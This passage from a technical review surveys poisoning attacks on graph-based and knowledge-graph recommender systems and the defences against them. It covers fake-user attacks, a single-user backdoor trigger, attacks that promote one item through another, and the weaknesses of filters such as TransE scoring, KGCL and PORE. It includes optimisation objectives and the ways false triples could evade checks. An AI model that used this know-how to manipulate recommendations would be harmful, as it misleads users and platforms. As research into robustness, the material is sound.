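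| Yahoo!Movies, matrix factorisation | 41.1 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Yahoo!Movies, NeuMF | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The original table labels the first column's results "No Attack", but they rise with the number of fake accounts, so they almost certainly come from the ordinary random attack. Without any attack, each of LibraryThing's 2,256 items would appear in 0.4% of top-ten lists on average.

The choice of victim changed these figures by up to 70 percentage points, while relatedness changed them by less than three. The target reached far more users with matrix factorisation than with the neighbourhood methods, although Merra and colleagues call the neighbourhood methods the most vulnerable.

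A third kind of fake profile, the bandwagon attack, gives popular items the highest possible rating. On LibraryThing, with 1% fake accounts, it put the target in 60.0% of the lists produced by matrix factorisation, compared with 76.6% for the random attack. Choosing the remaining items by relatedness added little or nothing. Merra and colleagues suggest that these profiles also promote the popular items, which then crowd out the target.

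### Matrix factorisation against a random walk

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) directly compares a graph-based recommender with matrix factorisation. The graph contains users, items and ratings, but no facts about items. The recommender learns no embeddings. It ranks items for user u by a random walk that starts at u and moves along ratings, and is more likely to follow higher ratings. At each step, the walk has a 30% chance of jumping back to u. The score p_ui is the long-run share of steps that the walk spends at item i.

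The attack adds fake users one at a time. It chooses the ratings w of each new fake user to minimise

‖w‖² + λ Σ_u Σ_i g(p_ui − p_ut), where g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/b))

Here t is the target, and the inner sum covers the items currently in u's recommended list. The parameter b controls how sharply g responds to differences in score. As the target overtakes an item in u's list, the g for that item falls towards 0. The fake user then gives the target the highest rating. It also rates the ten other items with the largest values in w, imitating genuine users' ratings of them.

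The attacker in the main experiment knew the ratings and the algorithm. Fang and colleagues then tested fake users designed for the random-walk recommender on a matrix factorisation recommender. They also tried an ordinary attack, not designed for either recommender, in which each fake user rates the target item and a random selection of other items. The table gives the percentage of users whose top ten recommendations included a randomly chosen target item, averaged over ten targets.

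| Dataset and share of fake users | Random walk, ordinary attack | Matrix factorisation, ordinary attack | Random walk, tailored attack | Matrix factorisation, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, none | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| MovieLens-100K, 1% | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| MovieLens-100K, 5% | 0.52 | 1.98 | 1.68 | 2.26 |
| Amazon Instant Video, none | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
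| Amazon Instant Video, 1% | 3.77 | 41.42 | 6.25 | 41.58 |
| Amazon Instant Video, 5% | 26.92 | 58.84 | 29.66 | 58.52 |

On both datasets, the ordinary attack raised the target's exposure by more percentage points in matrix factorisation than in the random-walk recommender. On MovieLens-100K, the tailored attack raised exposure more in the random-walk recommender, which it was designed for. However, this dataset has only 943 users, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about one user.

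Amazon Instant Video averages 4.5 ratings per item. An attack with fake users equal to 1% of its real users adds about 50 accounts, which give an average target item more than ten times as many ratings as it had. Fang and colleagues attribute matrix factorisation's large response to this increase, an explanation consistent with the formula for its item embeddings.

Large relative gains also depend on the starting point. On Amazon Instant Video, the tailored attack with 1% fake users raised the visibility of unpopular items in the random-walk recommender from 0.01% to 5.76% of users, or to about 580 times its original level.

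### Contrastive learning

Interaction-graph models can also differ from one another in vulnerability. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, compared LightGCN, which repeatedly combines neighbours' embeddings on the user-item graph, with four models that add contrastive learning. Contrastive learning makes two slightly altered copies of the data or the embeddings and adds a loss of the form

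L = −Σ_p ln [exp(z′_p · z″_p / τ) / Σ_n exp(z′_p · z″_n / τ)]

Here z′_p and z″_p are the two representations of user or item p, scaled to length 1. The sum in the denominator covers all users and items n, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the two representations of the same user or item become more similar to each other and less similar to those of other users and items.

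This is supposed to make recommendations more robust, and overall accuracy held up when Wang and colleagues added fake users with randomly chosen items. But the target items gained more exposure than they did with LightGCN. These results appear only in a chart.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to how the loss spreads out the embeddings. In LightGCN, popular items and active users form dense clusters, while rarely chosen items lie at the edges, far from most users. Contrastive learning pushes different items and users apart, which breaks up the clusters and narrows the gap between popular and obscure items. This gives genuine obscure items a better chance of being recommended, but also helps an attacker promoting an obscure item.

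The CLeaR attack chooses fake interactions that spread the embeddings further and raise the target's rank. It assumes full access to the model and adds one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. In its designers' tests, it gave the targets more exposure than the five other attacks did in all twelve combinations of contrastive model and dataset.

Contrastive learning can make promotion easier, but the absolute effects were small. With CLeaR, the hit ratio at 50 ranged from 0.15% to 2.46%. On DouBan, a dataset of Chinese film ratings, it reached 0.36% for the contrastive model XSimGCL, compared with 0.26% under the random attack. By comparison, an average item in DouBan's catalogue of 36,821 appears in 0.14% of top-50 lists.

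### A single fake user

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect from only one fake user. The attack installs a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, which in this case is a fake user who interacts with all 20 target items. The recommender should behave almost normally until this user appears.

The attack succeeded against LightGCN for 99% to 100% of the target users on four datasets. Target items filled an average of 71% to 92% of these users' top-ten lists. In the same tests, a random attack succeeded for only 19% to 27% of the target users. It added fake users equal to 20% of the original users, or about 6,400 fake accounts on Yelp.

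The budgets are not comparable, because the single-user attacker also influences how the recommender learns. Li and colleagues train the recommender with the combined loss

L = αL_trigger + βL_limit + γL_rec

L_trigger raises the target items' scores when the fake user is present. L_limit keeps the candidate items from drifting away from the target users before the attack, and L_rec is the ordinary recommendation loss. A neural network generates the fake user's embedding, whereas someone who opens an account can choose only that account's interactions.

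In LightGCN, the weight of user u in the representation of item v is 1/√(d_u d_v), where d_u and d_v are their numbers of neighbours. A fake user with 20 interactions therefore has the same weight as a genuine user with 20. Most of the effect must come from the attacker's control over training and the embedding, so the experiment is closer to tampering by an insider or model supplier than to ordinary data poisoning.

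Li and colleagues say that accuracy fell by no more than about 5%. This is true in percentage points, but on Amazon the hit ratio for genuine recommendations fell from 0.201 to 0.171, a relative loss of 15%.

### Promoting an item through another item

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce the number of fake accounts without interfering in training. They first promote an intermediate item that is closer to users' existing tastes than the target is. The fake users interact with both items, so the recommender learns to associate the target with the intermediate item.

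To choose the intermediate item, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on a public part of the interaction data. For each candidate, the attacker takes one optimisation step towards promoting it and measures how far the attack's loss falls. The candidate whose step lowers the loss most becomes the intermediate item, and the attacker selects the rest of the fake interactions by further optimisation.

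The attacked recommenders were WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, and ItemAE and Mult-VAE, which compress and reconstruct interaction data. None is an interaction-graph model. On Amazon Books, the attack put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of WRMF's evaluated users when fake users equalled 0.1% of genuine ones, and for 0.38% when they equalled 0.05%. The closest comparable attack never put the target in the top 20 with either number of fake users.

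Mao and colleagues say that earlier attacks typically needed at least 1% fake users. On a platform with a million users, that is 10,000 accounts, compared with 500 at 0.05%. The share needed depends on the dataset, however. With 0.5% fake users, Fang and colleagues had already raised a target's exposure on Amazon Instant Video from 0.19% to 3.23%.

IndirectAD uses fake accounts to associate the target item with a popular one. In a knowledge-graph recommender, a false triple could create a similar association, for instance by giving both items the same director. The attacker would then need write access to the graph instead of fake accounts.

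### Comparing the kinds of model

None of these six studies tests the same fake users on a knowledge-graph recommender and an otherwise identical interaction-only model. The experiments on KGCN and NeuMF come closest, but the two models differ in architecture. It is also unclear whether a knowledge graph would make fake users more or less effective. In the one-number version of CKE, true triples dilute fake interactions, but in KGCN, shared entities could pass the effect of fake clicks from one item to another.

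Differences among interaction-only models are large enough to hide an effect of the knowledge graph. On LibraryThing, the same random attack reached 6% of users with NeuMF and 77% with matrix factorisation. If KGCN's result fell between these two, it would not show whether the knowledge graph had made KGCN more or less vulnerable.

The hit ratios in the table are also not directly comparable, because the studies used lists of different lengths and KGAttack's figures come from a sampled ranking.

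| Study | Data falsified | Victim | Does the victim read a knowledge graph? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* | Interactions, chosen with a knowledge graph | PinSage, frozen | No | Hit ratio at 20 on MovieLens-1M rose from 0% to 67.2%, among about 100 items |
| *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* | Interactions, chosen with a knowledge graph | KGCN, retrained | Yes | Choosing items with the graph made attacks more effective; results only in a chart |
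| Merra and colleagues | Interactions, chosen with a knowledge graph | User-kNN, Item-kNN, matrix factorisation, NeuMF | No | Hit ratio at 10 on LibraryThing was 8.2% to 79.0%, with 1% fake users and exclusivity |
| Fang and colleagues | Interactions | Random-walk recommender | No | Hit ratio at 10 on Amazon Instant Video rose from 0.19% to 6.25%, with 1% fake users |
| Fang and colleagues | Interactions | Matrix factorisation | No | Hit ratio at 10 on Amazon Instant Video rose from 0.01% to 41.58%, with 1% fake users |
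| Wang and colleagues | Interactions | Four contrastive-learning models | No | Hit ratio at 50 was 0.15% to 2.46%, with 1% fake users |
| Li and colleagues | One fake user and the training procedure | LightGCN | No | Attack succeeded for 99% to 100% of target users |
| Mao and colleagues | Interactions | WRMF | No | Hit ratio at 20 on Amazon Books was 1.14%, with 0.1% fake users |

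## Experiments with defences

An operator can defend a knowledge-graph recommender by removing doubtful triples before training, by training the model to give them less weight, or by checking the recommendations afterwards. In their survey of poisoning attacks and defences, Wang and colleagues divide existing methods into the first two groups, filtering and robust training. The noise tests on models such as KGCL and SLIF-MR belong to the second group. These tests measure accuracy after random corruption, so they provide little evidence of how well a model resists an attacker who wants to promote one item.

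### Checking triples before training

The simplest filter rejects triples of the wrong type, such as one that names a year as a film's director. It would miss a false triple that names a real director, as well as the triples added in the ROAR attack, which always have a plausible form.

An operator can also train TransE on the graph and reject every triple whose distance d(h + r, t) exceeds a threshold. In the earlier example, *Avatar* plus "directed by" was 0.2 away from James Cameron, 0.6 from Kathryn Bigelow and 1.28 from Christopher Nolan. A threshold of 0.7 rejects Nolan but accepts Bigelow, although neither directed the film. The distance measures how well a triple fits the patterns in the rest of the graph, and a plausible false triple fits them well. A threshold of 0.5 would reject Bigelow too, but it would also reject any unusual true fact that fits equally badly.

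Strict filters can do a lot of damage by removing true triples. If 1% of the triples in a graph the size of MovieLens-1M's are false, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones removes about 3,400 false triples and 18,700 true ones.

Plausibility scores work worst for items with few triples. Suppose an item has no interactions, each of its triples pulls its embedding towards some point, and the embedding settles at the average of these points. If its only triple is false, the embedding fits that triple perfectly. If it has one true and one false triple, both fit equally badly, so the score cannot show which is false. With n true triples that agree with one another, the false triple's point is n times as far from the embedding as theirs. An operator could score each triple with a model that was not trained on it, but for a new item that model would have little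 other data to use.

A filter still limits what one false triple can do. In the example of neighbour averaging, a film with two true neighbours scored 0.40 for a user, and a false neighbour raised this to 0.83. If a filter accepted only entities within 0.5 of the true neighbours' average, one false triple could raise the score by at most 0.5/3 = 0.17, to 0.57, which is below the competing film's 0.60. Two false triples could raise it by up to 2 × 0.5/4 = 0.25, to 0.65, and the film would overtake its competitor.

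Automatic extraction produces plausible errors even without an attacker. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, examined graphs that language models had extracted from text for question answering. Typical errors attached a relation to the wrong entity, made it too general or reversed its meaning. The resulting triples still connected relevant entities, so relevance scores alone could fail to expose them. Their system, CS-RAG, breaks a question into steps and looks for triples with the relation each step requires. It then turns the candidates' scores into shares p and computes

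N = 1/Σp²

N, the effective number of candidates, is 3 when three candidates have equal shares and 1.2 when their shares are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If N is too high, the system consults the source text instead of following the graph further. Ma and colleagues report that answers remained stable when they injected errors into the graph. But an attacker could write a triple that matches the question closely enough to get most of the share, which would lower N and pass the check.

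Edit history provides evidence about a triple regardless of how plausible the triple looks. An operator could hold back triples from new accounts or triples with a high Wikidata revert score. Tests on past edits show that the score can find vandalism, but they do not measure how much holding back high-scoring triples would help a recommender.

A simpler proposal is to ignore every triple until it is more than a week old. This would exclude any falsehood that volunteers remove within a week, but it would also delay true facts about new items, and it would not stop a falsehood that nobody notices.

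### Agreement between two views of the graph

KGCL, the model that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Knowledge Graph Contrastive Learning for Recommendation*, uses contrastive learning to reduce the influence of unhelpful triples. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model makes two copies of the knowledge graph and deletes random triples from each.
2. It computes every item's representation from both copies, using attention over the item's neighbours.
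3. It measures the agreement between an item's two representations by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. It makes two copies of the user-item graph and deletes random interactions from each, using the agreement scores to set the probabilities.
5. A contrastive loss brings the two resulting representations of each user and item closer together, while the usual ranking loss fits the interactions.

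Step 4 is meant to keep interactions with high-agreement items, on the theory that noise affects these items less. The paper describes the probability in its formula as the probability of dropping an interaction, but it rises with agreement, so it is presumably the probability of keeping one.

Agreement can expose an odd neighbour but often misses a plausible one. The film from the earlier example has the embedding (0.2, 0.6) and true neighbours (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5), and the calculations here use simple averages instead of attention. If the first copy loses the false neighbour and the second loses the true neighbour (0.3, 0.5), the agreement is 0.905 when the false neighbour is (1.5, 0.1) and 0.991 when it is (0.7, 0.5). With all three neighbours present, the false neighbour (0.7, 0.5) still raises the film's score for the user (1, 0) from 0.40 to 0.57. Agreement is also measured for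 the whole item, so a low value doesn't identify the false triple.

Yang and colleagues mostly use "noise" to mean facts that are true but irrelevant. In one of their examples, the graph connects a news story about the baseball pitcher Zack Wheeler to his birthplace and to an operation he once had. A false fact about who directed a film is a different problem, because it would be highly relevant if it were true.

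The KGCL experiment added random triples equal to 10% of the graph and left the test interactions unchanged. It used Yelp2018 (reviews of local businesses), Amazon-Book, and MIND (a dataset of news readers). The table gives the percentage fall in recall at 20 on each dataset, calculated from the published scores. The fourth column averages the falls in both recall and NDCG over the three datasets.

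| Model | Yelp2018 | Amazon-Book | MIND | Mean fall, recall and NDCG | Average fall stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 13.57 |
| MVIN | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 8.81 |
| KGIN | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.37 |
| KGCL | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

The paper's averages are higher than those calculated from its own scores, but the models rank in the same order. KGCL lost the least on every dataset. Removing the contrastive learning on the knowledge graph lowered recall on the clean Amazon-Book data from 14.96% to 14.68%, but Yang and colleagues give no results for this variant on the noisy graph, so it is hard to tell whether KGCL resisted the noise because of the agreement scores or because it depends less on its graph.

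SGL, a contrastive model that uses only interactions, had a recall of 14.45% on Amazon-Book, higher than that of KGAT, MVIN or KGIN even before the corruption. An operator using one of those three models could have gained accuracy and removed the risk of graph poisoning by switching to SGL. KGCL did better than SGL even with the noisy graph, at 14.93%.

### Learning which triples to keep

Between KGCL and the more recent SLIF-MR came three models that aim to clean the graph more directly. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SLIF-MR*, compare all of them and outline how each works:

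- KGRec uses attention to score how well each triple explains users' preferences. The scores then guide two further training tasks, reconstructing the graph and comparing views of it.
- KRDN learns from the recommendation loss which triples to use in neighbour aggregation and prunes the others. It also prunes doubtful interactions.
- DiffKG uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to reverse gradual damage to its data. Here the model perturbs the graph step by step and learns to reconstruct it.

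KGRec and KRDN judge triples partly by whether they help to predict interactions. A popular film has thousands of interactions, which can show that a triple naming the wrong director does not help, but a new film has almost none. An attacker could also register fake users who watch both the new film and the named director's real films, so that the false triple helps to predict their choices. DiffKG shares a weakness with plausibility scores, because a false triple that follows the graph's usual patterns should be easy to reconstruct.

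On the unaltered Amazon-Book data, Guo and colleagues measured a recall at 20 of 0.1218 for KGRec, 0.1502 for KGCL, 0.1727 for DiffKG and 0.1766 for KRDN. These figures don't measure resistance to false triples. When Zhang and colleagues falsified every triple, KGRec lost more accuracy than the average model on all four datasets, though any filter can do little when the graph contains no true facts.

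### Combining the graph with text and images

SLIF-MR builds three representations of each item, one from the interactions, one from the knowledge graph, and one from the item's text and images, and combines them using attention. After each pass through the training data, the model links every item to the items with the most similar combined representations and adds these links to its graphs for the next pass. An additional loss pulls the three representations towards the combined one.

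The additional sources can help correct one another. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the text for *War and Peace* describes it as a comedy, while the knowledge graph lists its genre as history and war. The links between similar items also give each item more neighbours, which should dilute the effect of a false triple. But a seller can falsify the description and the attributes together, and a false triple that makes a product resemble a bestseller could cause the model to link the two.

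SLIF-MR also prunes its graphs at random, keeping an edge between nodes of degree d₁ and d₂ with a probability based on 1/√(d₁d₂). This reduces the dominance of popular nodes but favours triples about obscure items. If an entity has 12 triples, 1/√(d₁d₂) is 1/6 for its link to an item with three triples and 1/18 for its link to an item with 27. A false triple is therefore more likely to survive pruning if it is about an item with few triples, where it also has more influence.

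For the noise test, Guo and colleagues replaced the tails of randomly chosen triples. When they altered 20% of the triples in Yelp2018, or about 174,000, SLIF-MR's performance dropped 1.7% less than the strongest baseline's. They do not specify whether the 1.7% is in percentage points.

SLIF-MR had little accuracy to lose from a corrupted graph, because removing the knowledge graph altogether lowered recall by only 3.1% on Yelp2018 and 4.0% on Amazon-Book. Replacing 20% of the interactions on Amazon-Book with false ones did far more harm, lowering recall by 15.3%, compared with 19.6% for the best baseline. These averages may not apply to new items, because Guo and colleagues kept only users and items with at least ten interactions.

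Claims of robustness can refer to different kinds of noise. Sang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Graph Masked Contrastive Learning for Robust Recommendation*, also use facts such as a film's genre, but they tested their model by adding false interactions and redundant paths. One such path connects all users in the same age group. The MovieLens data have only nine age groups, so this path gives each user a huge number of loosely related neighbours. Every fact on the path may be true, so adding it does not test resistance to false facts.

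*Multi-Level Graph Attention Network Contrastive Learning for Knowledge-Aware Recommendation* (2026) continues this line of work and proposes contrastive learning at three levels as a remedy for noisy entities. Higher accuracy on ordinary data would not by itself show that such a model resists false triples.

### Checking exposure after training

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues measured how many users saw a chosen item. An operator could record each item's share of top-ten lists and flag any item whose share rises suddenly after an update to the graph. Genuine hits also rise suddenly, so a flag would only be a reason to inspect the item more closely.

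The operator could then compare the item's scores with and without the graph. In the example, the film scores 0.83 with the false triple and 0.20 without any neighbours. A large gap is only weak evidence of manipulation, because knowledge graphs are supposed to raise the scores of suitable items with few interactions.

Removing one triple at a time is more informative. The score falls to 0.40 without the false neighbour (1.5, 0.1), whereas removing either true neighbour raises it to 1.00 or 1.10. But if the attacker has added two such false triples, removing one of them only lowers the score from 1.05 to 0.83, so the operator would also have to try removing triples in groups.

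These proposed checks are based on the algebra of neighbour averages, not on experiments. They could mislead in a trained model because, as with Raman and colleagues' frozen KGCN, a model that always trained with neighbours may do badly when they are removed. A fairer comparison would use a second model trained on a graph that connects each item only to itself.

### Using the graph to clean interactions

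A knowledge graph can also defend against misleading interactions. In *Adapting Knowledge Graphs for Behavior Denoising in Sequential Recommendation*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use one to decide how much weight to give each interaction. Sequential recommendation predicts a user's next item from the order of past ones, but a history can include gifts, accidental clicks and other choices that reveal little about the user's tastes.

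Their method, AdaptedKG, looks for two-step paths between items in a user's history, such as two games by the same developer. Popular items and those with many triples have more paths to begin with, so the method compares each history with artificial ones made of items that are similar in popularity and degree. It keeps the kinds of path that are unusually common in the real history. It then measures how strongly these paths connect an interaction's item to the rest of the history, and compares the result with that of similar reference items. The interaction's weight is

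R = min(1, 2Q)

where Q is the share of reference items with weaker support, counting ties as half. An interaction with more support than 30% of the reference items gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or above the middle keeps its full weight. The weights reduce the influence of doubtful interactions both in the user's history and as examples of what to predict.

On a dataset from the games platform Steam, with 328,278 interactions and 462,016 triples, AdaptedKG raised the hit ratio at 10 of SASRec, a standard sequential recommender, from 12.2% to 14.1%. It also improved three recommenders that already had their own methods for cleaning interactions, by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

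The method treats the graph as reliable evidence, and Jin and colleagues tested it only with a fixed graph that they had not corrupted. The recommender does not use triples, so a false triple cannot change an item's representation directly. It could still make fake users' clicks look well supported, which would protect them from being down-weighted. This effect is limited because no interaction can get a weight above 1. An attacker could also delete triples to make genuine interactions with a rival's product look accidental.

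### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker, unlike a source of random noise, can adapt the false triples to the defence. For example, the attacker can choose only plausible entities to get past a TransE filter, or link an item to several similar entities so that its representations stay similar across KGCL's views of the graph.

When researchers test a defence against fake users only on existing attacks, new attacks defeat it, in what *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes as a cat-and-mouse game.

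*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested popular defences for graph neural networks that classify nodes, using attacks designed specifically against those defences. Most were little or no better than an undefended model. Tests with random noise could likewise overstate the protection that KGCL or SLIF-MR provides against such attacks.

### What a guarantee against fake users covers

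PORE proves a limit on how much a given number of fake users can change recommendations, whatever ratings they submit. It trains many recommenders, each on the ratings of s randomly chosen users. Each recommender votes on items only for the users in its own sample, and each user's list consists of the N items with the most votes. If there are only a few fake users, many samples contain none of them, so the attacker cannot affect those votes. For each genuine user, Jia and colleagues compute a number r such that at least r of the N original recommendations remain after any attack with up to e fake users, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

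A simplified example shows how r depends on e. Suppose that there are 6,040 genuine users, as in MovieLens-1M, that each sample contains 500 users, and that each recommender votes for one item. Without an attack, each of a user's ten recommended items gets a tenth of the votes. The percentages below cover only the samples that include this user and ignore estimation error.

| Fake users | Samples without a fake user | Votes each original item is sure to keep | Votes the attacker can control | Original items sure to stay in the top ten |
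|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 9.2% | 8% | 10 |
| 2 | 84% | 8.4% | 16% | 9 |
| 5 | 65% | 6.5% | 35% | 5 |
| 10 | 42% | 4.2% | 58% | 0 |

With two fake users, the attacker has enough votes to push one new item past an original one, but not two new items. Smaller samples are less likely to contain a fake user, but they give each recommender less data to learn from. Without an attack, voting did not reduce accuracy much. With 1,000 users per sample on MovieLens-1M, precision at 10 fell from 0.270 to 0.263 for a method based on item similarity and rose from 0.324 to 0.363 for one trained with Bayesian personalised ranking.

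The guarantee is much weaker against promotion than against general degradation. If r is 9 for every user, an attacker might still put the target item in the one remaining place on every list. The guarantee rules this out only for users whose r equals N, since their lists cannot change. Jia and colleagues do not limit the number of users who see a target item, and leave this to future work.

PORE's guarantee does not cover changes to triples. The proof works for any kind of recommender, so an operator could apply PORE to KGCN and limit the effect of fake users. But if all the recommenders whose votes PORE combines use the same knowledge graph, a false triple can affect every vote. The guarantee would then protect recommendations that the false triple had already changed.

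Extending the idea to triples would mean also giving each recommender a random sample of the graph. If each received 10% of the triples, a single false triple would be absent from 90% of the recommenders, and five false triples would all be absent from 59%. But if an item had only two true triples, 81% of the recommenders would lack both, so this protection would remove most of the information that makes a knowledge graph useful for new items.
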